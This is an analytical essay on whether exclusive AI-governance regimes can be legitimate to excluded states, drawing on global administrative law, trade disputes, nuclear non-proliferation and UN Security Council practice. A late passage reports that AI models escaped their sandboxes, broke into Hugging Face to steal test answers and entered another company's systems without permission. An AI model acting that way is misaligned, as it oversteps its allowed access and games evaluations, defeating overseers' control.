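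Scherz, in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, gives a more practical answer by demanding more of institutions that have more power. She distinguishes three levels of power by how many issues an institution's rules cover, how sensitive those issues are, whether the rules apply directly, and how much effect they have. At every level the institution must provide broad transparency and comparative benefits. A technical body such as the International Telecommunication Union need only add respect for human rights and the consent of democracies. At the middle level, Scherz replaces revisable terms, which she thinks are very hard to measure, with a formal mechanism for the people affected to contest a rule. At the top level, where she puts the European Union, she requires democratic representation.

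A regime that limited AI training around the world would deal with a sensitive subject, so Scherz's scheme would put it at least at the middle level. If other countries had no practical choice but to comply, it would belong at the top level. The scheme is much clearer than Buchanan and Keohane's standard, but it achieves that clarity by requiring more than information and reasons.

The criticism that the criteria are vague is fair if they are meant to set a threshold for passing, but weaker if they are meant to identify particular faults. As the compliance summary shows, readers don't need to rank the criteria to see that the two governments gave no reasons for the cap.

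### Publishing much and changing nothing

A regime might also publish thousands of pages, hold consultations and answer every letter without changing its behaviour. Karlsson Schaffer thinks the theory allows this because Buchanan and Keohane treat political conflict as if it were a lack of knowledge. Brazil, for example, may understand why the two AI powers want to keep frontier models to themselves and still object. In his view, giving reasons is "never enough" unless someone can penalise bad ones.

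Buchanan and Keohane can reply that such a regime wouldn't pass their test, since they require provisions for revising the terms as well as for publishing information. This reply works well against a regime with no procedure for revision, but less well against one that has a procedure and never revises anything, because the members can always say that they considered the proposals and found them inadequate. Outsiders could ask for a public record of proposals, answers and changes, but the members would still decide what to change.

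Their other reply is that officials want people to regard their institution as legitimate, so damaging information hurts them even without a formal penalty. The used-car comparison is less helpful here, because an excluded state can't avoid the effects of frontier AI the way a buyer can turn down a car. It can, however, withhold help. If the two powers need other countries to stop chip smuggling, report suspicious data centres or refrain from building rival models, a reputation for illegitimacy could do them serious harm. If they can manage alone, it may do them almost none. National legislatures don't hold the two powers to account on outsiders' behalf either, since the US Congress answers to American voters and China's legislature is hardly independent of its government.

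Past regimes offer a partial test of these views. If Buchanan and Keohane are right, powerful members should sometimes have changed their conduct because outsiders showed that it fell short of their promises, even when no court or fellow member was pressing them. Karlsson Schaffer's view implies that disclosure should have worked only where someone could already penalize them.

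## The view that outsiders are owed a hearing and a review

Published information and reasons let the world judge a regime in general, but they are less help to a particular country when the regime decides against it. If an exporting state is about to refuse Kenya the chips for a new computing centre, Kenya will want to argue its case before the refusal becomes final and have someone else review the decision afterwards. Some lawyers think international regulators owe outsiders both a hearing and a review. They use the term "global administrative law" for the rules that would secure both.

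The idea comes from domestic administrative law. A town council that wants to close a restaurant on health grounds must usually tell the owner, hear her side, explain its decision and let her appeal. She doesn't get a vote on the hygiene rules, and the council may still close the restaurant.

### What counts as global administration

*The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005) is the founding statement of this view. It argues that much of global governance is administration, meaning rule-making, adjudication and other decisions that are neither treaty-making nor simple settlement of disputes. Signing an agreement to control AI chips would be treaty-making, but a later decision under it to deny chips to a firm in Jakarta would be administration.

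Kingsbury and colleagues distinguish five types of global administration. The last column of the table adds a possible AI counterpart for each.

| Type | Who decides | Example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | A formal intergovernmental organisation | The UN Security Council's sanctions committees | A treaty body that inspects data centres |
| Network | National officials who cooperate informally | The Basel Committee, where central banks coordinate banking rules | Export officials who agree on a list of restricted chips |
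| Distributed | A national agency, on matters of foreign or global concern | American officials who restrict shrimp imports | An office that licenses chip exports |
| Hybrid | Governments and private bodies together | The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards | A council of governments and AI companies that sets safety tests |
| Private | A non-governmental body | The International Organization for Standardization | An industry group that certifies models |

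These types overlap in practice. A supplier group acts as a network when it draws up its list, and each member engages in distributed administration when it applies the list. If an outsider complains to the licensing office, the office may reply that the group made the rule, and the group may reply that each member makes its own decisions. Kingsbury and colleagues recognise this as a general problem, since several governments and bodies often share responsibility for one decision.

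### The four duties

Participation means that those affected by a decision can give the decision-maker their views and evidence before it is made. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that fights money laundering, lets even non-members comment before it lists them as uncooperative. Transparency gives outsiders the documents they need to take part.

A reasoned decision includes answers to the main arguments people made. When the Basel Committee revised its capital rules for banks, it posted drafts, invited comments and gave reasons for its changes.

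Review means that a court or another independent body can reconsider the decision. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, for example, hears complaints from people affected by the Bank's projects. It can only report and recommend, and it mostly considers whether the Bank followed its own policies.

Kingsbury and colleagues admit that few global bodies let outsiders take part in making general rules, and that the bodies usually don't have to explain the rules they make. These duties are better established where a body singles out a particular person or country.

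They also describe three purposes these duties might serve: keeping officials within their instructions, protecting rights, and promoting democracy. An exclusive AI regime could most easily adopt the second, because those rights can belong to states as well as individuals. The United States and China could both accept a duty to hear Indonesia without agreeing on democracy or most other issues.

### Disregard

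*Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart, 2014) argues that specialised global regulators systematically favour powerful states and well-organised businesses. Stewart, one of the field's three founders, gave the name "disregard" to their neglect of weaker groups and individuals, which is the injury these procedures should prevent.

The working-paper version, *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014), explains that disregard can be procedural or substantive. Regulators show procedural disregard when they don't find out how a decision will affect people, don't let them submit evidence, or ignore them when giving reasons. They show substantive disregard when they give those people's interests too little weight and so make decisions that harm them without justification. Stewart's examples include development banks that funded dams without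 properly considering the communities they displaced, and the UN's refusal to compensate Haitians after its peacekeepers brought cholera to the country.

Regulators can disregard outsiders without disliking them. Stewart blames much of this disregard on tunnel vision, because an agency with one mission has little reason to learn about anything else. An office that exists to keep advanced chips away from China will notice a smuggler in Singapore long before it notices a delayed hospital project in Ghana. Disregard is therefore the typical injury to bystanders, though not to China, which gets plenty of attention as the target of the controls.

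Stewart applies the concept of disregard to groups and individuals, and says that disregard of weaker states raises significantly different issues. One difference is that a state such as Ghana, unlike a displaced villager, has an embassy in Washington to represent it. But an embassy can't do much if the licensing office has no procedure for hearing it.

He also doesn't think everyone who loses from a decision has a claim. The World Trade Organization can ignore a firm ruined by foreign competition, because promoting competition is part of its job. An AI regime could likewise ignore a company that merely wanted to build a forbidden model, but not a hospital that lost its computers because an official misread a form.

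Stewart sorts the possible remedies into three groups:

- Decision rules determine who takes part in making the decision, for example by voting.
- Accountability mechanisms let a particular person or body demand an account and impose a sanction or obtain another remedy. He recognises five kinds: electoral, hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal and legal.
- Other regard-promoting measures influence decision-makers without giving anyone that power. They include transparency, consultation, reason-giving, reputation and market competition.

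This definition of accountability is narrower than Grant and Keohane's, which included market pressure and reputation. In a workshop memo on a paper that also excluded these two, Keohane (2006) agreed that they typically lack the core features of the other mechanisms, such as a right to demand an account.

The classification shows why lawyers emphasize review so strongly. Powerful members rarely share their votes, and Stewart finds that most accountability mechanisms belong to those who delegated the power or supplied the money. Legal review is generally the most promising mechanism for outsiders. Without it, a hearing is only a regard-promoting measure, although Stewart thinks transparency, consultation and reason-giving can have a considerable effect when combined.

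Open procedures also tend to attract people who already have influence. Stewart notes that when the Basel Committee invited comments on its rules, most came from academics and major industry groups. *Response to Richard Stewart, Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014) observes that many affected people don't participate because they find the process hard to follow or come from the developing world. A right to comment on chip controls might mostly benefit chip companies unless somebody paid for poorer countries to use it.

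### States as trustees

Stewart is concerned with regulatory bodies, but a single state can do outsiders just as much harm. Benvenisti (2013), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, compares the modern state to the owner of a small apartment in a high-rise shared by two hundred families, none of whom can leave. He can't ignore his neighbors as he might on a remote estate.

Benvenisti's (2013) article summary in *AJIL Symposium* gives three grounds for a state's duties to foreigners. First, people can't control their own lives if foreign governments make decisions that shape those lives. Second, governments must recognise the equal moral worth of all individuals, and so must justify treating foreigners differently. Third, each state has exclusive use of part of an earth that belongs to everyone, so it should explain that use to everyone else.

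He derives some minimal duties from these grounds. A state must consider foreign interests when it makes policy, give affected foreigners a voice, and accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe it may even have to accept some loss. It may still favour its own citizens. It owes these duties whether or not other states reciprocate.

Benvenisti directly challenges the argument that an exporter may refuse to sell whatever it owns. In his view, states don't fully own their resources. The United States could still keep its chips, but it would have to consider how its refusal affects Kenya and explain the decision to Kenya. It would also have to warn Kenya about a dangerous AI incident if it could do so without any loss to itself.

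Rulers have often used talk of trusteeship to excuse colonialism, and an AI power could likewise claim to hold frontier AI in trust for humanity while excluding everyone else from it. Benvenisti answers that his theory limits powerful states by bringing foreigners into their decision-making, and doesn't entitle a state to interfere abroad.

Replying to critics in the same *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti used a dispute over Japanese whaling to show how little the duty might require. Japan was issuing permits to kill whales for research, and Australia argued that Japan had to show that the permits had scientific value. On Benvenisti's minimal account, Japan would have to supply evidence and take other views seriously, but it would make the final decision. He called this an "imperfect" obligation because no court could enforce it, though public shaming might. In 2014 the International Court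 of Justice went further and ordered Japan to revoke its existing Antarctic permits, because the design of its research programme wasn't reasonable in relation to the programme's scientific aims. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019.

### Shrimp and turtles

The best-known case of a great power having to give outsiders a hearing concerned American restrictions on shrimp imports. Shrimp trawlers' nets can drown sea turtles, so the United States made its own shrimpers fit turtle excluder devices, grids that let shrimp through but steer turtles out. In 1989 Congress also barred shrimp from countries whose fishing endangered turtles. To keep selling to the United States, a country generally had to be certified each year as protecting turtles about as well as the United States did. In practice, American officials required countries to adopt essentially the American programme, including the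 devices.

The US government at first applied the law only to countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave them three years to adapt. After American environmental groups sued, a US trade court ordered the government in December 1995 to apply the law worldwide by the following May, which left Asian exporters about four months. The exporting countries had no formal way even to answer the officials who judged them, although the environmental groups had been able to change the policy through a court.

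India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In October 1998 its Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted that trade law allowed measures to conserve turtles. But it ruled that the United States had applied this one in an arbitrary and unjustifiably discriminatory way, for several reasons:

- The United States required essentially its own programme, without considering whether a different one would work as well in other waters.
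- It rejected shrimp caught with approved devices if the country of origin lacked certification.
- It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the complainants, and it gave them much less time.
- It gave countries no "formal opportunity to be heard, or to respond to any arguments", in the words that Kingsbury and colleagues quote from the ruling. A rejected country received no written reasons and had no appeal. It learned of the decision from its absence from the list of certified countries.

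The United States kept the law but issued new guidelines in July 1999. Officials would accept programmes as effective as the American one, and would admit individual shipments of shrimp caught with the devices even from uncertified countries. They would also warn a government that was likely to be refused certification, consider its response, explain any refusal and reconsider it on request. The United States also offered technical help and began working towards an agreement to protect turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

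Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to lift the ban until there was an international agreement. In October 2001 the Appellate Body sided with the United States. It held that the United States had to negotiate seriously and in good faith but didn't have to reach an agreement, because otherwise any country could block the ban by refusing to sign. The ban could stay as long as those efforts continued.

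Malaysia had therefore won better treatment, though the restriction remained. The new rules gave exporters ways to sell shrimp that they hadn't had before. It is hard to say how much the hearing contributed, because the Appellate Body had also demanded flexibility and negotiation, and either might have helped exporters more than a chance to talk to officials.

The case also counts against the view that only other privileged states can move a great power, since four developing countries brought the complaint. Defenders of that view can correctly reply that the ruling depended on the United States having already agreed to let the World Trade Organization judge it. But the Appellate Body derived a hearing for shrimp exporters, which nobody had negotiated, from a general ban on arbitrary discrimination.

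### A hearing before a chip refusal

Suppose the American export office is about to refuse a licence for 20,000 chips for a public computing centre in Nairobi, because its files link the builder to a smuggling case. Under global administrative law, the process might go like this:

1. The office notifies Kenya's government and the buyer that it intends to refuse.
2. They have thirty days to object. Kenya might show that the file confuses two companies with similar names, or it might offer to replace the builder and admit inspectors.
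3. The office answers Kenya's main points in writing, without revealing how it learned about the smuggling.
4. Reviewers who took no part in the refusal read the whole file and can send the decision back.

American law already gives exporters a limited form of hearing and review. The Commerce Department normally tells an applicant that it intends to deny a licence, gives reasons as far as security allows, and waits twenty days for a reply. But the applicant is usually the seller, and a chip company may argue hard for the sale yet know very little about a builder in Nairobi. Appeals stay within the department, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review.

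The procedure would be most useful for correcting mistakes of fact. If the office refused because Kenya had reached a quota, evidence about the builder would not change the decision. Kenya would need a chance to comment when officials set the quota, which is the kind of participation global bodies offer least often.

Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a control, since buyers may stockpile chips before a ban begins. In an urgent case, the office could act at once and hold the hearing a few weeks later. Written reasons are riskier when the outsider is a target like China. The office could give targets a shorter explanation, but that would give it a reason to call any difficult outsider a target.

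Review is the hardest step to arrange. In some security cases, Britain uses special advocates, lawyers cleared to see secret evidence and argue on behalf of someone who can't see it. Kenya could choose an advocate from a list of cleared Americans. The advocate would be less independent than an international panel but much easier for Washington to accept.

### Who made this law?

No world legislature exists to enact global administrative law, so a state like Kenya can't vote for it. Kingsbury and colleagues concede that the usual sources of international law probably can't account for it either. Treaties seldom regulate administrative procedure, and when they do, they usually bind states rather than international bodies. Customary law comes mainly from what states do, and general principles of law require wide agreement among legal systems.

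One reply broadens the idea of a source of law. Kingsbury (2005), in *The Administrative Law Frontier in Global Governance*, argues that this body of law belongs to a new *jus gentium*, which many kinds of actors build up through practice, rather than to a law made only between states. But somebody has to decide whose practice counts. Kingsbury and colleagues admit that their models are European and American, and that better procedures could help to legitimise an unjust order. The Indian legal scholar B.S. Chimni has taken this last criticism much further.

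In reply to his critics, Benvenisti avoids the problem by basing the duty on the inherent dignity of individuals, who existed before states did, rather than on international law. That may be a good moral argument, but a licensing officer can accept it and still have no legal duty to open Kenya's letter.

His position has some legal support. The final report on his research project, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, concludes that existing law already imposes duties towards foreigners, even if they aren't acknowledged as such. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, points out that the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court was discussing what states owe to future generations, so the opinion is only distantly related to whether outsiders are owed a hearing on chip exports.

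A more practical reply is that treaties and national law can create particular duties. The shrimp exporters relied on a trade agreement that the United States had signed. The European Court of Human Rights requires its member states to ensure that international bodies they empower protect rights to an equivalent standard, and in the Kadi litigation European judges reviewed the measures that carried out UN sanctions. Congress could likewise order the Commerce Department to hear foreign governments, but Kenya's parliament has no such power over the department. Kingsbury and colleagues acknowledge that a country's own law offers little protection against another state's administrators.

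The objection is therefore weaker against chip controls, which trade agreements already cover, than against a two-power treaty on training large models. Outsiders would have a moral claim to a hearing under such a treaty, but probably no legal right to one unless the two powers included it in the text.

### The security exception

Even trade law may not guarantee excluded states a hearing or a review when the exporter invokes security. The main trade agreement on goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or trade in military supplies. It also lets a member withhold information on security grounds. The United States says it alone can judge whether the exception applies to its actions, although a trade panel rejected that reading in a 2019 case about Russia. The exception is easier to invoke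 for advanced chips than for sea turtles, because governments routinely describe chips as a security interest.

Kingsbury and colleagues accept that security may justify lower procedural standards, as it often does in domestic law. But they note that even the Security Council's sanctions system had adopted some minimal requirements to give reasons and allow review. A need for secrecy might justify giving a short summary instead of a full explanation, or holding a hearing after the decision instead of before it, but it doesn't justify refusing to read evidence that the office has confused two companies.

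That reply explains how an honest exporter should behave. It doesn't help Kenya with an exporter that uses security as an excuse. Kenya would need an independent reviewer to expose the excuse, and the exporter can refuse one by citing security.

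## The view that only shared power or equal limits will do

Suppose an exporting state gave Kenya everything that advocates of explaining and reviewing export decisions ask for. Kenya might still go without advanced chips, because the rules reserve the best ones for other countries and the export office applied those rules correctly.

Some critics think the main wrong done to excluded states is the unequal rule itself. A law that denied women the vote wouldn't become acceptable if officials explained it courteously and fixed every error in the voting register. In their view, reports, observer seats and hearings may help a regime apply its rules accurately, but they can't justify giving some states rights that it denies to others.

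### Domination without interference

One version of this argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Republicans define freedom as not living at someone else's mercy. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time.

The philosopher Philip Pettit applied this idea to states in *Legitimate International Institutions* (2010). One state dominates another if it can interfere in the other's affairs and the other has no control over whether or how it does so. For Pettit, international institutions are legitimate only if the states subject to them share control over them. An AI power could give Kenya an excellent explanation of every decision and still dominate it, because Kenya would have no control over whether the power decided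 differently next time.

Pettit sees some value in hearings. In his work on domestic politics, the power to contest decisions is one of the main protections against domination, provided that a challenge can change the result. By that test, the shrimp exporters gained some freedom at the World Trade Organization, because their challenge forced the United States to rewrite its guidelines. A right only to submit comments would have given them almost none.

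Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, extend the argument to citizens, who are themselves exposed to domination when their state is dominated, even if it is formally independent. Ronzoni (2024), in *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, points out that a dominating power often needn't act or even threaten to act, because weaker governments anticipate what it might do. Her example is a government that keeps its labour standards low for fear that multinational companies will leave.

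The same could easily happen with AI. If Kenya's hospitals ran on American models, its parliament might drop a tax on American cloud companies for fear that Washington would restrict access to the models. No American official would have made a decision, so there would be nothing to publish or hold a hearing on, but Kenyan voters would still have lost some control over their own taxes.

Ronzoni wants institutions strong enough to stop states from dominating one another but too weak to take over their powers, so she stops short of a world government. Other republicans find this too centred on states, and *Free states for free citizens!?* notes that some of them would go as far as a world federation.

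The United States could cut Kenya off from its models without any international agreement, so Kenya's vulnerability doesn't come solely from an exclusive regime. This is only a partial objection to the argument, because a two-power agreement could make Kenya's position worse by closing off Beijing as an alternative and stopping Kenya from building its own model.

### Chimni on fair procedures and unfair rules

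Chimni (2005), in *Co-option and Resistance*, argues that a transnational capitalist class shapes international law to its own advantage and to the detriment of poor countries. He worries that if reformers improve only the procedures, people may think institutions have become more responsive when the rules are as unjust as before. Global administrative law, he writes, "may only legitimize unjust laws and institutions".

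Chimni reads the shrimp case very differently from the lawyers who praised it. In earlier disputes over tuna and dolphins, trade panels had rejected American import bans designed to protect animals outside the United States. The shrimp ruling let one stand, so on this reading the exporters were consulted but lost the principle that had protected them. Chimni also quotes the legal scholar Greg Shaffer, who observed that the State Department revised its procedures but still made developing countries' shrimpers use the American devices. That seems a little harsh, because the new guidelines did, at least on paper, allow other programmes that were equally effective.

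He doesn't think procedure always serves the powerful. His most hopeful example is the UN refugee agency, which decides in many poor countries who counts as a refugee and received about 66,000 individual claims in 2001. In 2004 campaign groups complained that it relied on secret evidence, gave rejected applicants no reasons and had no independent appeals. The agency published new standards the next year. The groups welcomed them as an important step but were dismayed at the lack of progress on secret evidence and appeals. Better procedures could help refugees because refugee law already gives them a right to protection, whereas Kenya has no comparable right to advanced chips.

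Chimni thinks co-option is the more likely result, and calls global administrative law "a very limited tool of resistance and change". Even that limited role, he argues, would require progressive underlying rules with a strong human rights element, an open culture inside the institutions, and campaign groups that take up the cause of those affected. Poorer states and campaigners would also need money and technical help, a treaty guaranteeing access to information and, if possible, independent teams to monitor decisions. He draws partly on India, where the poor seldom manage to use administrative law even though it is a democracy.

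A treaty that reserved frontier AI for two powers would from the start fail to meet the demand for progressive rules. Chimni's account of who benefits fits AI less well, since American chip companies have lobbied against export controls that cost them sales, and one of the two powers is run by a Communist party. But his warning about procedure doesn't depend on that account, because governments can use a fair-looking process to defend unfair rules whether they are protecting investors or national security.

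### "Nuclear apartheid"

India objected to unequal rules on nuclear weapons, refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and eventually built the weapons itself. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and carried out five more tests in May 1998. Singh (1998), a senior adviser to India's prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in India's hands if they made the five recognised powers safer. He called the different standards "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" and said India would accept either universal disarmament or equal security for everyone.

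Singh thought the parties made the five arsenals permanently legitimate when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. It had been due to run for 25 years, so until then one could regard the arsenals as a temporary exception.

India had also had many chances to be heard. Singh lists its proposals for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965, a ban on use in 1978, a freeze in 1982 and phased disarmament in 1988. The nuclear powers rejected most of them. This is probably the best evidence in his article that a chance to speak doesn't satisfy a state that objects to the rule itself.

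It's less clear that the inequality caused the tests. Singh himself also cites China's arsenal and its nuclear help to Pakistan. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, partly because relations with China had improved, and that the tests had nothing to do with the principled case against nuclear apartheid. Other analysts point to the ruling party's ideology and electoral calculations. Nearly every other country has joined the treaty on unequal terms, in return for security, access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Most outsiders evidently found the inequality tolerable, or at least better than the alternatives.

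Singh's argument applies easily to AI. If frontier models make the United States and China richer and safer, Brazil can ask why they would be dangerous in Brazilian hands. A defender of the regime can answer that each extra developer adds another chance of disaster, even though Brazil is no more reckless than anyone else. That is a good reason for Brazil to hold back, but it applies to the two existing developers as well.

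A state may also drop the complaint once it is admitted. Singh titled the last section of his article "Join the club". In 2008 India won a special exemption that let it import nuclear fuel without signing the treaty, and in November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration as a member of Pax Silica.

### Who is complaining about AI groups

China has become the most persistent critic of exclusive AI groups. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In June 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said AI should not belong to major countries (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). In August reporters asked about an American plan to tell signatories of an "AI Opportunity Partnership" that they couldn't join duplicative initiatives. Another spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that all countries have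 the right to choose their partners (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026).

China also speaks on behalf of others. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) reports that a third spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, asked about the American project to verify cargo in Panama, called exclusive groups bad for progress in Latin America and the Caribbean. His statement isn't evidence that Latin American governments agree with him, though they may.

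China is a major country with a group of its own. *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Guo invited more countries on October 26 to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) expects an American-led club for allies and a Chinese-led club for the Global South, while the two leaders manage incidents between themselves, and Europe watches from outside. China also has a Security Council veto and a recognised nuclear arsenal.

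Developing countries have often asked for inclusion without denouncing any particular group. The BRICS governments, including Brazil, India, South Africa and China, declared in July 2025 that AI governance should address the needs of all countries and have the UN at its core. BRICS is selective too, since existing members must agree to admit new ones. Science and Technology Daily cites a September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which found many middle powers "joining everything" rather than choosing sides. Those governments seem to want benefits from both camps more than they want to abolish either.

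### Membership, votes and equal limits

These complaints mix up three demands: membership, a share in decisions, and limits that bind the privileged states equally. A regime could grant any one of them and refuse the other two.

Membership is usually the easiest concession to grant. Pax Silica can admit Kazakhstan without changing who leads the group, and each new member reduces the number of excluded countries that might complain. But a member may have no privileges, like the non-nuclear parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and admitting one country does nothing for those that remain outside.

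A share in decisions means a vote on the rules or a veto over them. This demand follows most directly from Pettit's argument, because a share gives a state some control over the power it lives under. A vote does not guarantee equal treatment, though, since a majority can adopt unequal rules.

Under equal limits, the United States and China may do only what Kenya may do. India's first preference on nuclear weapons was equal limits. China's public objections to exclusive groups mostly concern membership and the freedom to choose partners, and include no proposal to limit China's own models. García Herrero notes that Xi didn't agree to slow AI development at the Washington summit either.

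### Would vetoes for all block any agreement?

The usual reply to demands for shared power is that an agreement requiring everyone's consent will never happen. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 190 states independently has a 99 percent chance of accepting a draft AI treaty. The chance that all accept is only about 15 percent. The calculation is crude because real governments influence one another, but a few determined opponents would be enough to block the treaty.

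The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. India was one of the 44 and refused to sign. Singh complained that the clause was coercive because it put pressure on India to accept a treaty it had rejected, but it also let India help block the treaty for everyone. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, it still isn't in force, and the states that haven't ratified it include the United States and China.

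Majority voting would avoid this problem, but states without frontier AI would hold most of the votes. The two powers would be unlikely to join a body in which those states could order them to shut down their best models.

Equal limits don't require equal votes. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every party, and India joined it at the start, along with the ban on biological weapons. Singh cites both as proof that India accepts rules that are "comprehensive, universal, and nondiscriminatory". Yet the chemical convention's executive council has 41 seats, and the treaty favours states with large chemical industries for some of them. So India accepted unequal influence over a ban that applied equally to everyone. Washington and Beijing could similarly negotiate a limit on AI training between themselves, as long as they obeyed it too.

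A rule that applies equally to every state can still lock in an existing advantage. Singh dismissed the test ban as "ratifying the nuclear status quo", because the nuclear powers had already carried out more than 2,000 tests. Proposals to slow AI have met the same suspicion. After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to "pace the frontier", García Herrero pointed out that a slowdown that also bound China would freeze the race while the Americans were still ahead. China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering.

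To answer this suspicion, the two powers would have to set the limit below what they had already built and retire some of their own models. The chemical weapons precedent is less encouraging here, because by the 1990s the great powers had little military use for poison gas. They would give up far more by renouncing frontier AI, and a limit high enough to avoid that loss would leave their lead intact.

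## Whether openness has restrained the UN Security Council

The Security Council is a good first test of these views because outsiders have been asking it for decades to open up, and it has partly done so. It has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block a non-procedural decision by voting against it.

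Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the UN's members give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. Because the excluded states delegated this power, they have a better claim to an account of how it is used than outsiders would have against a two-power AI regime. But they can't take the power back, because any change to the veto needs a Charter amendment that all five permanent members would have to ratify.

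### Who may speak

Two articles of the UN Charter let states outside the Security Council join its discussions without a vote. Article 32 requires the Council to invite any state that is party to a dispute under discussion. Article 31 lets any other UN member take part when the Council considers that state's interests "specially affected", so the Council decides who counts as affected. Rule 37 of the Council's rules of procedure, which have been "provisional" since 1946, puts these articles into practice. Rule 39 covers invitations to experts, officials and other guests.

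Since the 1970s, Council members have done much of their bargaining in consultations closed to non-members. In the 1990s the Council began to compensate by holding more open debates, where any UN member may ask to speak. The Arria formula, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992, lets a Council member host an informal meeting with almost anyone. Albania and the United Arab Emirates used it to discuss AI and hate speech in December 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

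Open debates let states outside the Council speak, but often only after members have negotiated any text. Article 24 of the UN Charter also requires the Council to report annually to the General Assembly. Governments have long complained that the report mostly lists meetings and documents and explains little about why the Council acted or failed to act.

The Council's two most recent September meetings on AI show how much the format matters. South Korea's president chaired an open debate in 2025 (Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A United Nations record of the resumed session lists Singapore's minister Vivian Balakrishnan and the president of the European Council, António Costa, among the speakers.

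France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explains in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he called the meeting of September 23, 2026 because of serious accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI models had escaped their isolation from the internet and broken into the Franco-American company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered another company's systems without permission. Barrot adds that it would be naïve to think governments knew about every incident.

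Four guests briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the participants as Council representatives, AI experts and executives. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports remarks from only five governments, those of the permanent members.

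Three company chiefs could address the Council on frontier AI, but neither account mentions a speaker from any government outside it. It's hard to say that AI "specially affects" Kenya more than Peru, so Article 31 is nearly useless here unless the Council invites everyone. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face came closest to making the excluded states' case when he warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world.

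There is a case for the narrower format. Four briefers and fifteen governments can have something like a conversation, and the two companies whose models had misbehaved had to appear in public before governments that could question them. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for better ways to report AI incidents, which would also help outsiders. But nobody at the meeting was responsible for asking whether those reports would reach countries that weren't there.

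### Note 507 and the Small Five

The Council has collected its promises about its own conduct in a document known as Note 507, first issued in July 2006 and revised in 2010, 2017 and December 2024. The 2024 version has 168 paragraphs, which cover topics including publishing the monthly programme, briefing non-members after closed meetings, consulting countries that supply peacekeepers and choosing committee chairs. Non-members can quote the note, but no court or other body can make the Council follow it.

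Outside pressure probably helped to produce the first version. A group called the Small Five (Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland) had circulated a draft Assembly resolution on the Council's methods four months earlier. The group tried again in May 2012 with a bolder draft. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) describes two of its proposals:

- A permanent member that cast a veto, or meant to, should explain how this fitted the Charter and international law, and the Council should circulate the explanation to all UN members.
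- Permanent members should not use the veto to block action against genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

All the permanent members strongly opposed the draft, even its request that they explain themselves. Some other states also opposed it because they feared that discussing working methods would distract from changing the Council's membership. Some of these states hoped for permanent seats of their own. The UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, then advised that the draft needed a two-thirds majority in the Assembly instead of a simple majority, and the Small Five withdrew it.

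The Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group took over the cause in 2013 and now has 27 members. Its 2015 code of conduct commits states not to vote against credible action to stop mass atrocities. The code has the support of 130 UN members, but France and the United Kingdom are the only permanent members of the Security Council among them. A similar French and Mexican pledge had 107 supporters in March 2026, and France counted 121 by August. France is the only permanent member to back that pledge, so most of the states that have signed the two pledges have no veto.

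### What outsiders were still asking for in August 2026

The Council holds a yearly open debate on its working methods. On August 19, 2026, it invited nearly fifty non-members to take part, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council* (2026). New Zealand spoke for the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) group, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade published the statement as *United Nations Security Council*.

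| What ACT asked for | How things stood on August 19 |
|---|---|
| A real October 1 deadline for choosing committee chairs, with a fallback if members disagree | Members still hadn't agreed on chairs for 2026 |
| Official results of the straw polls on candidates for UN Secretary-General | Members had failed to agree on publication in May, and the results leaked |
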